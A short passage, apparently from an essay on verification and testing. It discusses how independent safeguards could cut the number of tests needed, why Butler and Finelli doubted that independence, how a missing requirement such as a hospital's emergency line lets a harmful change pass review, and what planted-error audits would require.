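About 400 tests would thus replace 11,000, but only if the safeguards fail independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli found hard to justify. If nobody has listed the hospital's emergency line among the network's requirements, the engineer and the verifier could both approve a change that cuts it off. The planted mistakes would also have to be as hard to catch as the ones that get past the engineers.
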